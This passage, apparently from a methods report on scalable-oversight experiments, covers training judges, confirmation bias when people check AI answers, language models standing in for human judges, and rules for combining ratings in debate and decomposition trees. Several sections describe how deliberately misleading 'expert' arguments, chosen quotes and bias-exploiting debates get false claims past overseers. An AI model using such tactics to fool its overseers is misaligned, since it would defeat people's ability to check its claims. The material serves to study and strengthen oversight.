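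Teaching the workers to give honest probabilities was harder. During training, the researchers showed them a quadratic score, which penalises a judge by the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth. Many workers wrongly concluded that they would score highest by always being as confident as possible. Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared error, and a judge has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming 100% earns 1 point when right and 0 when wrong, an average of 0.70. Claiming 70% earns 0.91 when right and 0.51 when wrong, an average of 0.79. Khan and colleagues had all the workers play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus for an hour or two before the main experiment.

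An experimenter can train each person until they reach a set standard, such as 17 right answers out of 20, instead of training everyone for a fixed time. People who can retry will sometimes pass by luck. A judge who is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of passing any one set of 20, but a 43% chance of passing at least one of five. If the standard is two passes in a row, that judge has about a 1% chance of meeting it on any two sets, while a judge who is right 90% of the time has a 75% chance. Each set needs new questions, or people can pass by remembering the answers.

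If only a third of recruits pass the filter, the experiment shows only what that third can do. The researchers should report how many people they dropped and use the same pool for the floor, the ceiling and the tree. If they trained the tree's workers but measured the floor with new recruits, the effect of the training would look like an effect of decomposition.

More training may also fix some of the errors in the film-review experiment. Judges' difficulty with complex steps contributed to eight of the nine false positives (false claims that passed). Ought suggested giving these judges practice and feedback but had not tried it. It also suggested simplifying the steps, which would help even if judges cannot improve.

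### Telling people apart from questions

Once every worker has judged several questions, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation in accuracy comes from the people, the questions, practice and depth. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct judgment = a + b × depth + c × practice + person + question

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The coefficient b is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and c measures improvement with the number of trials so far. The last two terms are random effects. The model assumes that workers' skills and questions' difficulties each vary around an average, and it estimates how widely. Without these terms, the analysis would treat 50 judgments by one careless person as if they came from 50 different people.

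Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a model of this kind in *Confirmation bias*, a study of people who check an AI's answers. Each participant gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the model used the log-odds, which had a standard deviation of 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions. The average participant ended up giving the right answer a probability of about 77%. A participant one standard deviation better would give it about 82%. The average participant would give it about 89% on a question one standard deviation easier and about 59% on one that much harder.

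In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the questions mattered much more than the people, so adding questions does more than adding participants to make a result general. However, they had screened their participants, and an unscreened crowd may vary more. When both conditions use the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, unless decomposition helps on some questions and hurts on others.

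### A large crowd or a smaller committed group

Experimenters can collect about the same amount of data from many people who each do a little or from a few who each do a lot. Xu and colleagues recruited more than 420 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and collected three to five answers to each of 1,886 questions, or roughly 13 to 22 answers per person. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 Upwork freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, or about 5,100 answers in total.

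The crowd is quicker to recruit, and no individual can affect the results much, but its members have little time to learn a difficult role. They also had no special expertise, and Xu and colleagues caution that experts might produce very different results on the science questions. Even this crowd was too small to reliably detect an improvement of 0.4 points from combining people and AI. Xu and colleagues put the chance of detecting it at 5.4%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

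The Upwork participants had already completed a small version of the task and proved punctual, committed and cooperative. Each saw the questions in a different random order, so learning over the weeks did not favour particular questions. But at least one participant had someone else do the work, which the rules allowed. In a decomposition experiment, this would make person effects harder to estimate and could let one person see several parts of the same tree, so substitutes should have their own accounts.

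Selecting workers by their past performance can work better than relying on what they report about themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges of debates between people averaged 84% accuracy, but everyone in the top half scored at least 90%, and the best two were right in all 36 of their debates. Picking the best judges after seeing the scores exaggerates their lead. Still, two judges with 84% accuracy would get all 36 right only about once in 500 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be luck alone.

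In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges' self-reported experience with judging debates, taking part in them or solving mystery puzzles was not associated with higher accuracy. Knowing about the particular bias that a manipulated debate used did not help judges resist it, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. An experimenter should therefore choose judges by their accuracy in a scored trial.

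Workers' prior beliefs also affect results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used Prolific to recruit people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single AI adviser, lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depended on the judges' prior beliefs.

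### Confirmation bias among overseers

People who check an answer after seeing it tend to look for evidence that supports it. Recchia and colleagues studied this confirmation bias with questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In both studies, participants gave their own estimate first, which provides a solo score for every question. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

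In the first study, 192 people from Prolific questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. This made no significant difference overall but helped on the questions the AI got wrong.

The AI's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants gave the right answer in 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the AI had switched to the right answer. Another 12 right answers came from slips, outside help or prior knowledge, or came without any useful information. In the other 40, participants caught contradictions or worked out the answer by probing. So people detected the AI's mistake through questioning in about a fifth of the 192 cases, although they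 answered correctly in nearly two fifths.

In the second study, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes on online research. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, the questions covered the exact meaning of two verbs in the options. This is close to decomposing an evaluation into subquestions, except that one person handled all of them.

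The list did not help. Participants with it averaged 73%, and those without it averaged 74%. Given the spread of the scores, the true effect is probably between about three points worse and one point better. Subject specialists had judged only about 40% of GPT-4's questions likely to guide a non-expert well, so the result is stronger evidence against these lists than against subquestions in general.

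After researching the questions, participants in both groups had become more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Another possible reason is that online sources mislead people on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having some participants research the question before they see the AI's answer.

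Ten people who worked without any AI also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points, compared with four for those who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points over 48 questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled both strong and weak participants towards the AI's 75%.

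A judge in a decomposition tree would be less exposed to this bias if the experimenters hid which answer the AI preferred. Recchia and colleagues warn that overseers in practice may guess the AI's view even when not told, so a confirmatory experiment could include a condition in which judges know the AI's view.

Participants' own knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for more than one turn did worse. Some of the gain may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's. Such a gain does not require anyone to evaluate an argument, and it will shrink as models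 learn more of what people know.

### Pay and effort

A bonus for good judgments could make workers try harder, but these studies provide little evidence on this. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, on top of £18.16, had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 scored at least ten points higher on similar questions when it imitated a participant's side of the conversations, and no one earned it. Participants had little control over that, so the result is weak evidence about bonuses for correct answers.

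In the second study, participants in the second wave received $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question. Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74% in both waves. Those with the list of research questions did worse than the others in the first wave and about as well in the second. But the second wave consisted of different people, and Recchia and colleagues had also changed the instructions, including how strictly they required participants to spend 20 minutes on research.

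Pay affects who signs up as well as how hard they work. The economist Herbst separated these effects in a wage experiment. Hourly pay lowered workers' output by an estimated 6.3%, while an hourly offer 10% higher attracted additional workers whose output was higher by 1.4% of the average. These figures measure output, so they may not carry over to the accuracy of careful judgments. Still, an experimenter who raises pay between a depth-1 phase and a depth-2 phase may get better workers in the second phase as well as more effort from the same ones. To measure only the effect on effort, the experimenter can recruit everyone at the same advertised rate and then offer a random half a higher one.

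## Using language models in place of human workers

Researchers use language models in decomposition experiments for two reasons. Some expect the workers in a real oversight system to be models and want to know whether those models do better when they divide the work, so they need results about models. Others want to learn about human overseers but use models because people are slow and expensive. Their results are useful only if people would have behaved in much the same way.

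An experiment with model judges can predict how a tree of models will perform without predicting how a tree of people would. Suppose a single model judge is right 70% of the time and a tree of model judges is right 85% of the time. A company that plans to build trees from the same model can expect a gain of about 15 points on similar questions. The result is much less useful to a company that plans to employ people, because their accuracy when working alone might differ from the model's, and the tree might help them less or even make them less accurate.

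### Ought's trials with GPT-2

In 2019, Ought thought machine learning was not yet good enough at open-ended reasoning, so it gave human participants the roles it hoped to automate later. It also ran a few projects with the language model GPT-2, partly to keep the human experiments close to what models would eventually need and partly to estimate when models could take over. This work produced a system that answered about 30% of Complex Web Questions.

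GPT-2 learned to imitate human decompositions of estimation questions only if each example followed a rigid format: a formal restatement of the quantity, a line for each part and a formula for combining them. Ought also confirmed on small decomposition tasks that each halving of a model's error on new examples multiplies the training data needed by the same factor. If that factor is five, cutting the error to a quarter takes 25 times as many examples. Estimating the factor for different kinds of estimation question helped Ought settle on the rigid format.

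By 2026, researchers could assign language models the roles of expert, judge and planner using written instructions alone. The difficulty was now getting a capable model to work like a person with limited abilities.

### Five ways to limit a model

A human judge who has 90 seconds and one page of an unfamiliar document lacks information, time, expertise and probably patience. Each way of limiting a language model removes something different.

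| Method | What the model loses | Human limitation it resembles | What the model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the text | The facts in the text | Not having read the document | Its reasoning and general knowledge |
| Use a weaker model | Some knowledge and some reasoning | Lack of expertise | Abilities that may not match any real person's |
| Shorten the context | Sight of other material | A reading limit, or a poor memory | Unlimited thought about what it does see |
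| Cap the thinking tokens | Reasoning before the answer | Little time to think | Everything in the prompt |
| Tell it to act limited | Nothing | Someone's idea of a limited person | Everything |

A token cap therefore resembles a short deadline for thinking but not for reading, which a hidden text or a short context imitates better.

Weaker models also have oddly uneven skills. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had 11 models take the place of people in nine published experiments on business decisions. In one experiment, some simulated customers knew what a product was worth and only had to compare two payoffs, such as keeping $4.00 or buying the product and ending up with $3.00. The smallest model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, chose the better payoff 39% of the time, worse than chance. Yet the same model reproduced both findings of an experiment on forecasting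 demand, and few people would manage the forecasts but struggle with the comparison.

Telling a model to act limited is the weakest way to limit it, because the model still has whatever it is supposed to lack. In Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, GPT-4o played a user who edits summaries for a particular audience. When the researchers simply asked it to revise, it rewrote summaries that were already suitable. It behaved more realistically when they asked in a separate call whether the summary was appropriate and requested an edit only if the answer was no. Similarly, an experimenter who wants a judge to know only the first paragraph should send only that paragraph.

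### Model and human judges of the same kind of debate

In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 started from a much higher floor than people did and gained 5.5 points, compared with 16.3 for people. Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. A researcher who used GPT-5.2 in place of people would therefore have reported about a third of the human gain, and one who used Claude Sonnet 4 might have reported that debate does harm.

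Whether people or the model gained more from debate also depends on the unit. People gained more points, but debate removed a slightly larger share of GPT-5.2's errors, about 36% (5.5 of 15.1 points) compared with about 28% of people's (16.3 of 58.7 points). An experimenter who plans to compare gains across kinds of worker should choose between points and shares of errors before seeing the data.

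### Experiments repeated with simulated participants

A language model standing in for human workers has to lead researchers to the same conclusion about the difference between conditions, though it does not have to match every human answer. Hoq and Weninger (2026) tested whether models do this in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, using an experiment in which 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these participants, 244 saw each headline with a label from an AI system, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate".

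For each human rating, a model received the headline, the label if there was one, and a short description of the participant that covered their politics and, where available, details such as age and education. The model then gave its own rating, and Hoq and Weninger ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated data.

| Result | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
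| Extra points for headlines from one's own political side, compared with the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Share of variation that the label accounts for (partial η²) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with people's changes in rating after the label | n/a | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 came close to people on all three. A researcher using Llama would have concluded that politics makes no difference and that labels have an enormous effect. Hoq and Weninger write in their discussion that all the models detected the effect of political alignment, but their results show that Llama did not. Llama's correlation of 0.72 also shows that a model can move in the right direction on most headlines and still exaggerate the effect many times over.

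The models were set to always give the same answer to the same prompt. Two participants with the same description therefore received identical simulated ratings for the same headline and condition, so the simulated sample contained fewer distinct judges than the 522 people it copied. A decomposition experiment that ran its model judges this way could collect a thousand judgments, only a handful of them distinct.

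Zhang and colleagues covered more experiments, nine in all. They counted a finding as reproduced if the models' answers showed an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.01, and required both findings when an experiment had two. In their results table, 54 of the 99 combinations of model and experiment met this standard. The best models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters, each reproduced seven experiments, and LLaMA 3.2 3B reproduced one.

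The success rate was 67% when each participant decided alone and 39% when participants affected one another. The second case is closer to a decomposition tree. In one such experiment, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for later customers. If some customers know the product's quality, a long wait suggests that it is good, and a short wait suggests that informed customers turned it down.

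No model reproduced both halves of this reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's purchase rate after a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1% when informed customers might be present, so it apparently took a long queue as a good sign. But after a one-week wait, it bought almost every time in either case. GPT-4's purchase rate after a one-week wait fell from 100% to 11.7% when informed customers might be present, but it treated longer waits simply as a reason not to buy.

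Workers in a tree need to make the same kind of inference. For example, a judge who receives a reply without a quote should wonder whether the expert looked for one and found nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking each role separately, since a weak worker in one role can make a good worker in another look bad. With some of their models, the informed customers chose badly, so the uninformed customers who came after them saw a misleading queue.

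#### Answers that differ in size and spread

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' answers often had the wrong distribution even when the effect was right, and that a mismatch in spread was an important reason. In the forecasting experiment, the optimal weight on the latest error is 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it is unstable. People used weights of 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4 used 0.16 and 0.33. The other large models in this comparison also reacted less than people did.

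The paper describes models as more rational than people on average in the experiments with single decision-makers. That holds for forecasts of stable demand, but when demand was unstable, people were within 0.05 of the best weight, while GPT-4 was about 0.6 away. A model used in place of people can therefore perform better than they do in one condition and much worse in another, so the difference between conditions will be misleading even if the average error looks acceptable.

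Asking models to reason step by step sometimes brought the distribution of their responses closer to people's and sometimes moved it further away. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words helped more consistently, but experimenters need human data to choose those settings.

#### Simulated editors and real ones

Gröner and Chiou tested whether a system could learn someone's writing preferences from their edits. They compared a baseline with two methods, one that showed the system earlier edits and one that kept a running list of preferences. With simulated users, both methods beat the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving.

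Thirty people then did a similar task. The baseline group and the group whose earlier edits served as examples did not improve significantly between their first and last summaries. The group with the list of preferences did improve, but Gröner and Chiou distrusted this result because people in that group seemed tired and mostly cut sentences without rewriting anything. They concluded that neither method was worth its cost, which contradicts the simulation.

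The simulated users were also easier to learn from than people. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and their style was more extreme and more consistent. GPT-4o both wrote the summaries and simulated the users, so the system was learning the preferences of a copy of itself. An oversight experiment has the same problem if one model is both expert and judge, because the judge may accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

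The evidence against the simulation is weaker than the contradiction suggests. The three human groups had only eight to 13 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. A less strict filter led to much the same conclusions, but quick, careless editing is a real human limitation, and removing people who do it makes the human sample more like a model.

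### Personas that change between conditions

Simulating participants with a language model gives an experimenter less control than it seems to, according to *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The apparent advantage over a real experiment is that the experimenter can put the same participant through every condition. But a prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in its context, including the experimental condition. The model may play this man as a serious athlete if a health coach talks to him in technical terms, and as someone who rarely exercises if the coach talks generally.

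Let L be the traits in the prompt, X all the person's traits, a the condition and Y the response. In a randomised experiment with people, the average response in condition a is the average of

E[Y | a, X] over P(X | L)

and in a simulated experiment it is the average of

E[Y | a, X] over P(X | a, L)

The only change is the extra *a* in the second distribution, so the mix of people can differ between conditions. Lin and colleagues call this user drift and argue that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study, in which groups may differ for reasons other than the treatment.

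Suppose careful readers judge 90% of arguments correctly and hasty readers 60%, and that depth makes no difference to either. Real judges, split evenly between the two types, would score 75% at both depth 1 and depth 2. If the model plays a careful reader half the time at depth 1, but the tidy layout of a depth-2 argument leads it to do so 80% of the time, simulated judges will score 75% at depth 1 and 84% at depth 2, and the second layer will seem to add nine points.

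To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something the condition could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They ask in a separate branch of the conversation, so the answer does not influence the main result. Then they compare the answers between conditions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 50% of simulated judges at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2 claim a university degree, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Small samples produce some distance by chance, so an experimenter should also run one condition twice and measure the distance between the two runs.

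They found substantial drift in simulated surveys and in conversations about books and films, although its size varied a lot between models. To reduce it, they asked the simulated people for more details and added the answers to the persona in both conditions. Details related to the topic usually reduced the drift, though not for every model, while general details such as income and education sometimes made it worse. For most purposes in a decomposition experiment, a judge needs no persona, and leaving it out removes at least the most obvious source of drift.

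### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to replace people with a language model often report the model's rate of agreement with people and then decide that it is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test with a definite pass mark for whether the model represents a group of people about as well as a member of that group does.

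1. At least three people and the model judge the same items. Fifty to 100 items are often enough.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the rest of the group.
3. The model's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score is the share on which they do at least as well as the model, so ties count for both.
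4. A statistical test checks whether the model's score is higher than the person's score minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. The researcher repeats this for everyone in the group and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for an untrained crowd. The test statistic for each person is

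t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the person's score minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the difference across items, and n is the number of items.

Suppose three readers and a model each judge the same 100 steps as valid or invalid. The readers are unanimous on 70 steps, and the model gives the opposite answer on ten of those. Reader A disagrees with the other two on five steps, and the model matches the majority on four of them. Reader B disagrees with the other two on ten steps and reader C on 15, and the model matches the majority on eight and 12 of these, respectively.

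| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the model is closer to the other two | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Steps on which the reader is closer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ties | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| Model's score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reader's score | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| p-value with a margin of 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| p-value with a margin of 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

With a margin of 0.15, the model wins against all three readers and passes. With a margin of 0.10, it wins only against reader C, which is not enough to pass. Reader B's p-value of 0.03 would be significant in a single test, but the correction for three tests requires the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.018. The researcher's choice of margin therefore determines whether the same judgments justify replacing people, so the margin belongs in the pre-registration.

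Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But success varied within datasets. When judging images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. So an experimenter should test a model separately on each kind of step, such as checking a quote or deciding whether subclaims support a root claim.

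A poor judge can also pass when one answer is much more common than the others. On one question about the consistency of summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B passed largely because it did so too. Similarly, if nearly all the steps in a tree are valid, a model that always answers "valid" could pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rare answers. An experimenter can also report results for valid and invalid steps separately.

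The result also depends on the quality of the human group. A good model may fail if people often disagree, because there is no clear consensus to match, and a mediocre model may look like an improvement if the people do poor work. In simulations where people and models were equally accurate, the model passed with a margin of 0.2 and fewer than 50 items, but failed with margins below 0.1. A model can therefore fail because the experiment was too small or the margin too strict.

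Before a model replaces human judges in a decomposition experiment, a test should compare it with people who work under the same limits as those judges. The test should cover each condition, because a model that matches people at depth 1 but is slightly too generous at depth 2 could pass overall and still create a false effect of depth.

### Keeping some human ratings

A researcher can have a language model rate every item and people rate a random sample, rather than choosing between the two. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how large the sample needs to be. The simplest estimate is the model's average rating across all items plus the average difference, on the sample, of the human rating minus the model's.

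For example, suppose a model marks 74% of 2,000 steps as valid. On a random sample of these steps, people mark 66% as valid and the model marks 72%. The estimate of what people would have said about all 2,000 steps is 74% − (72% − 66%) = 68%. If the model is a bad judge, the estimate is less precise but still valid, because the human sample corrects it.

The number of human ratings, n, depends on three quantities. N is the number of items that the model rates, n* is the number of human ratings that the study would need without a model, and R² measures how well the model's ratings predict people's, from 0 to 1. Rearranging Kim's formula gives

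n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

If a study would need 200 human ratings without a model, and a model with an R² of 0.7 rates 2,000 items, then N/n* is 10, the fraction is 9/0.3 = 30, and n is 2,000/31, which rounds up to 65. The table below gives the number of human ratings needed for other values.

| R² | With 400 model ratings | With 2,000 model ratings | Minimum, however many the model rates |
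|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

An R² of 0.7 is demanding. For true-or-false judgments with both answers equally common, it requires agreement on about 92% of items. At 80% agreement, R² is only 0.36, and the study would still need about 133 of the 200 human ratings. The researcher has to estimate R² in a pilot, and an overestimate will make the study less precise than planned.

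The 2,000 items also have to be distinct. Asking the model about the same 200 steps ten times does not raise N, because the repeated answers give no new information about how people would judge other steps.

When a model predicts people better on some items than others, people should rate more of the items where it does poorly. Kim gives an example with two sets of 500 items, where the model's R² is 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The smallest sample that is as precise as 200 human ratings has 94 items, 33 from the first set and 61 from the second. Sampling both sets at the same rate would take about 101, so the reduction is modest. Ratings of different depths also need separate samples because the correction may differ between them. A single correction for the whole experiment would leave in any bias that favours one depth.

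### Which jobs to give to stand-ins

Models are most useful as stand-ins when an experimenter needs many trials and the results do not have to hold for people. A pilot with models can reveal an ambiguous instruction, a text limit that leaves no room for the question, or a tree that never ends, all within an afternoon. Gröner and Chiou used their simulation this way, cutting the human study from 20 summaries to ten after seeing that scores levelled off early. Unlike people, models can also judge every version of a tree in fresh calls, with no practice, fatigue or memory of earlier steps. (They may still have memorised the answers.)

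Repeating a judgment with copies of a model adds limited information because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If ten judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as precise as that of 1.8 independent judges. Using several different models can reduce the correlation, but models that learned from similar text may still share errors. Models' lack of fatigue and practice effects is also a limitation as well as an advantage, since human overseers will have both effects.

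Choosing a stronger model does not solve this. The largest model in Hoq and Weninger's study resembled people most, but the strong judges in Carro and colleagues' study knew most of the answers before the debate started. A stronger model may reproduce people's opinions better but the gaps in their knowledge worse.

Trees can also mix people and models. For example, models can check quotes, which accounts for most of the judgments in a tree, while people judge how the subclaims fit together. To test whether this changes the result, an experimenter can run a small set of trees with people in every role, then rerun them with models in one role at a time. If accuracy at the root shifts when models check the quotes but not when they judge the top step, the quotes need human judges. Randomly assigning people and models to nodes would allow the same comparison within larger trees, as long as the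 experimenter records whether a person or a model judged each node.

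## Combining many judgments into one measured result

Ought's film-review experiment produced 2,722 ratings, each giving one judge's probability that one step of one argument was valid. To turn them into an accuracy figure, the researchers had to merge the ratings for each step, decide which steps passed, derive a verdict on each claim and compare it with the expert's. The rules they chose affected the measured accuracy more than adding a second layer to the trees did.

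### From ratings to a verdict

At least four judges rated each step, and Ought compared a chosen percentile of their ratings with a threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. With linear interpolation, the 25th percentile is three quarters of the way from the first rating to the second, at 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%.

The percentile sets how much agreement a step needs. With a 50% threshold, using the 50th percentile is much like a majority vote on whether the step is more likely valid than not. The 25th percentile requires about three quarters of the judges to think so, and the 1st percentile requires nearly all of them.

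A claim counts as true only if every step passes. This weakest-step rule makes sense because one bad step can ruin an argument, but it also magnifies judges' mistakes. Suppose a judge is right about a valid step 80% of the time. If one judge rates each of five steps, a true claim is accepted only 33% of the time. With a majority vote of five judges per step, it is accepted 74% of the time, and with nine judges 91%, if the judges make their mistakes independently. In 2019, Ought concluded that even skilled participants would sometimes misread a question, and it began giving the same subtask to several people so that a malicious expert could not win because of one participant's avoidable mistake.

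### Results at the three depths

Ought cared most about precision (the share of accepted claims that are true). For each depth, it searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
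| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

Rejecting every claim without reading it would have been correct about 51% of the time. Depth 0 scored higher only because the judges accepted two claims, both true.

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought reported restricting the analysis to the 49 with at least four ratings for every step. Leaving out one true and one false claim would put the depth-1 accuracy between 63% and 67%. This matters little for the conclusions, but a reanalysis of the published data should use the same claims at every depth.

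At depth 2, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest rating, because an average tree had about 32 ratings. A single rating well below 23% was usually enough to reject the claim. Other rules gave very different results on the same ratings. In the table below, the counts in the second, fourth and fifth rows follow from Ought's published rates, and those in the third row follow from its description of each tree's weakest step.

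| Percentile and threshold at depth 2 | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 25th, 25% | 23 | 16 | 59% | 65% |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 60% | 59% |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 60% | 55% |

The three alternative settings that Ought published, in the second, fourth and fifth rows, gave accuracies from 55% to 67%. (For the fourth row, it listed nine false claims that passed, but its published rates fit eight.)

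### When precision matters more than accuracy

The rules in the second and third rows have nearly the same accuracy, 67% and 65%, but an overseer could not use them interchangeably. The second rule accepted one false claim and rejected 15 true ones, while the third accepted 16 false claims and rejected one true one.

Precision matters more when someone will act on an accepted claim and the action is hard to undo, such as releasing an AI system because a tree accepted the claim that it is safe. Setting the cutoff for a medical test involves a similar choice. According to *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables*, a test that leads to a risky treatment should have few false positives and high precision, while a test for a fast-growing disease should miss as few cases as possible. An overseer can tolerate more false acceptances if an expert rechecks every accepted claim.

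Accuracy is enough when the judge has to choose between two answers and exactly one is honest, as in Ought's Pitchfork game. In that case, accepting the dishonest answer always means rejecting the honest one.

A precision figure from an experiment with equal numbers of true and false claims will not carry over to other mixtures. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* makes the same point about how common a disease is. At depth 2, the judges accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones, which gives a precision of 91% with equal numbers of each but only 54% if one claim in ten were true. The 4% comes from one acceptance in 25 false claims, which is also compatible with an underlying rate as high as 20%. At that rate, precision for the one-in-ten mixture would be 19%. Experimenters should therefore report the acceptance rates for true and false claims separately,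 so that readers can calculate the precision for their own mixture.

An overseer who rejects most true claims may let the expert try again with a better argument. If each attempt gets an independent verdict at the depth-2 rates, 80% of true claims will pass within three attempts, but so will about 12% of false ones. After ten attempts, a third of the false claims will have passed. An experiment that allows one attempt is therefore weak evidence of how a system that allows many attempts will perform.

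### Why judges disagreed and false claims passed

Ought expected combining ratings to smooth out occasional errors, but judges disagreed widely about the same step. For most steps, the average rating was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims got high ratings from everyone, but no false claim was obviously false to all the judges.

This pattern helps explain why the lowest ratings were so useful. A false step comes with quotes that an expert picked to make it look true, so most judges find it plausible and only a few notice the problem. Averaging hides those few judges' low ratings, while using a low percentile lets them determine the result. However, a low percentile can also let one careless judge cause a true claim to be rejected.

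Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough to participants. An experimenter could check this by having some judges rate the same steps again a few weeks later. Judges who contradict their own earlier ratings are probably guessing or not paying attention, and clearer instructions may not help much. If each judge gives the same ratings again but the judges still disagree with each other, they probably understand the question differently, and the experimenter can fix this by rewriting the question.

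Ought found that complex steps contributed to eight of the nine false claims passing. In eight of the nine, including seven with complex steps, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed in three cases, and badly chosen rebuttals in two.

More judges would not have fixed many of these errors. Let S be a false claim, q a short quote and t the full review. Ought described many of its claims as having this structure:

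P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A careful judge who sees only the quote should rate the claim above 60%. Fifty careful judges would do the same, and the step would pass a 50% threshold. These judges reason correctly from bad evidence, so the rebuttal has to supply what they are missing. Ought proposed letting the second expert rebut by making claims and adding quotes, instead of only quoting. For the film that China had banned, the second expert could then have written that the review never praises the spread of the film's political statement.

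### What 49 trees can show

The judges' verdicts were right for 34 of the 49 trees at depth 2. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

where n is the number of trees. It gives 56% to 82%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that such intervals are too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, another simple formula, or a Bayesian one. The difference is greatest for extreme results. Both claims accepted at depth 0 were true, so the usual formula puts the precision at exactly 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%.

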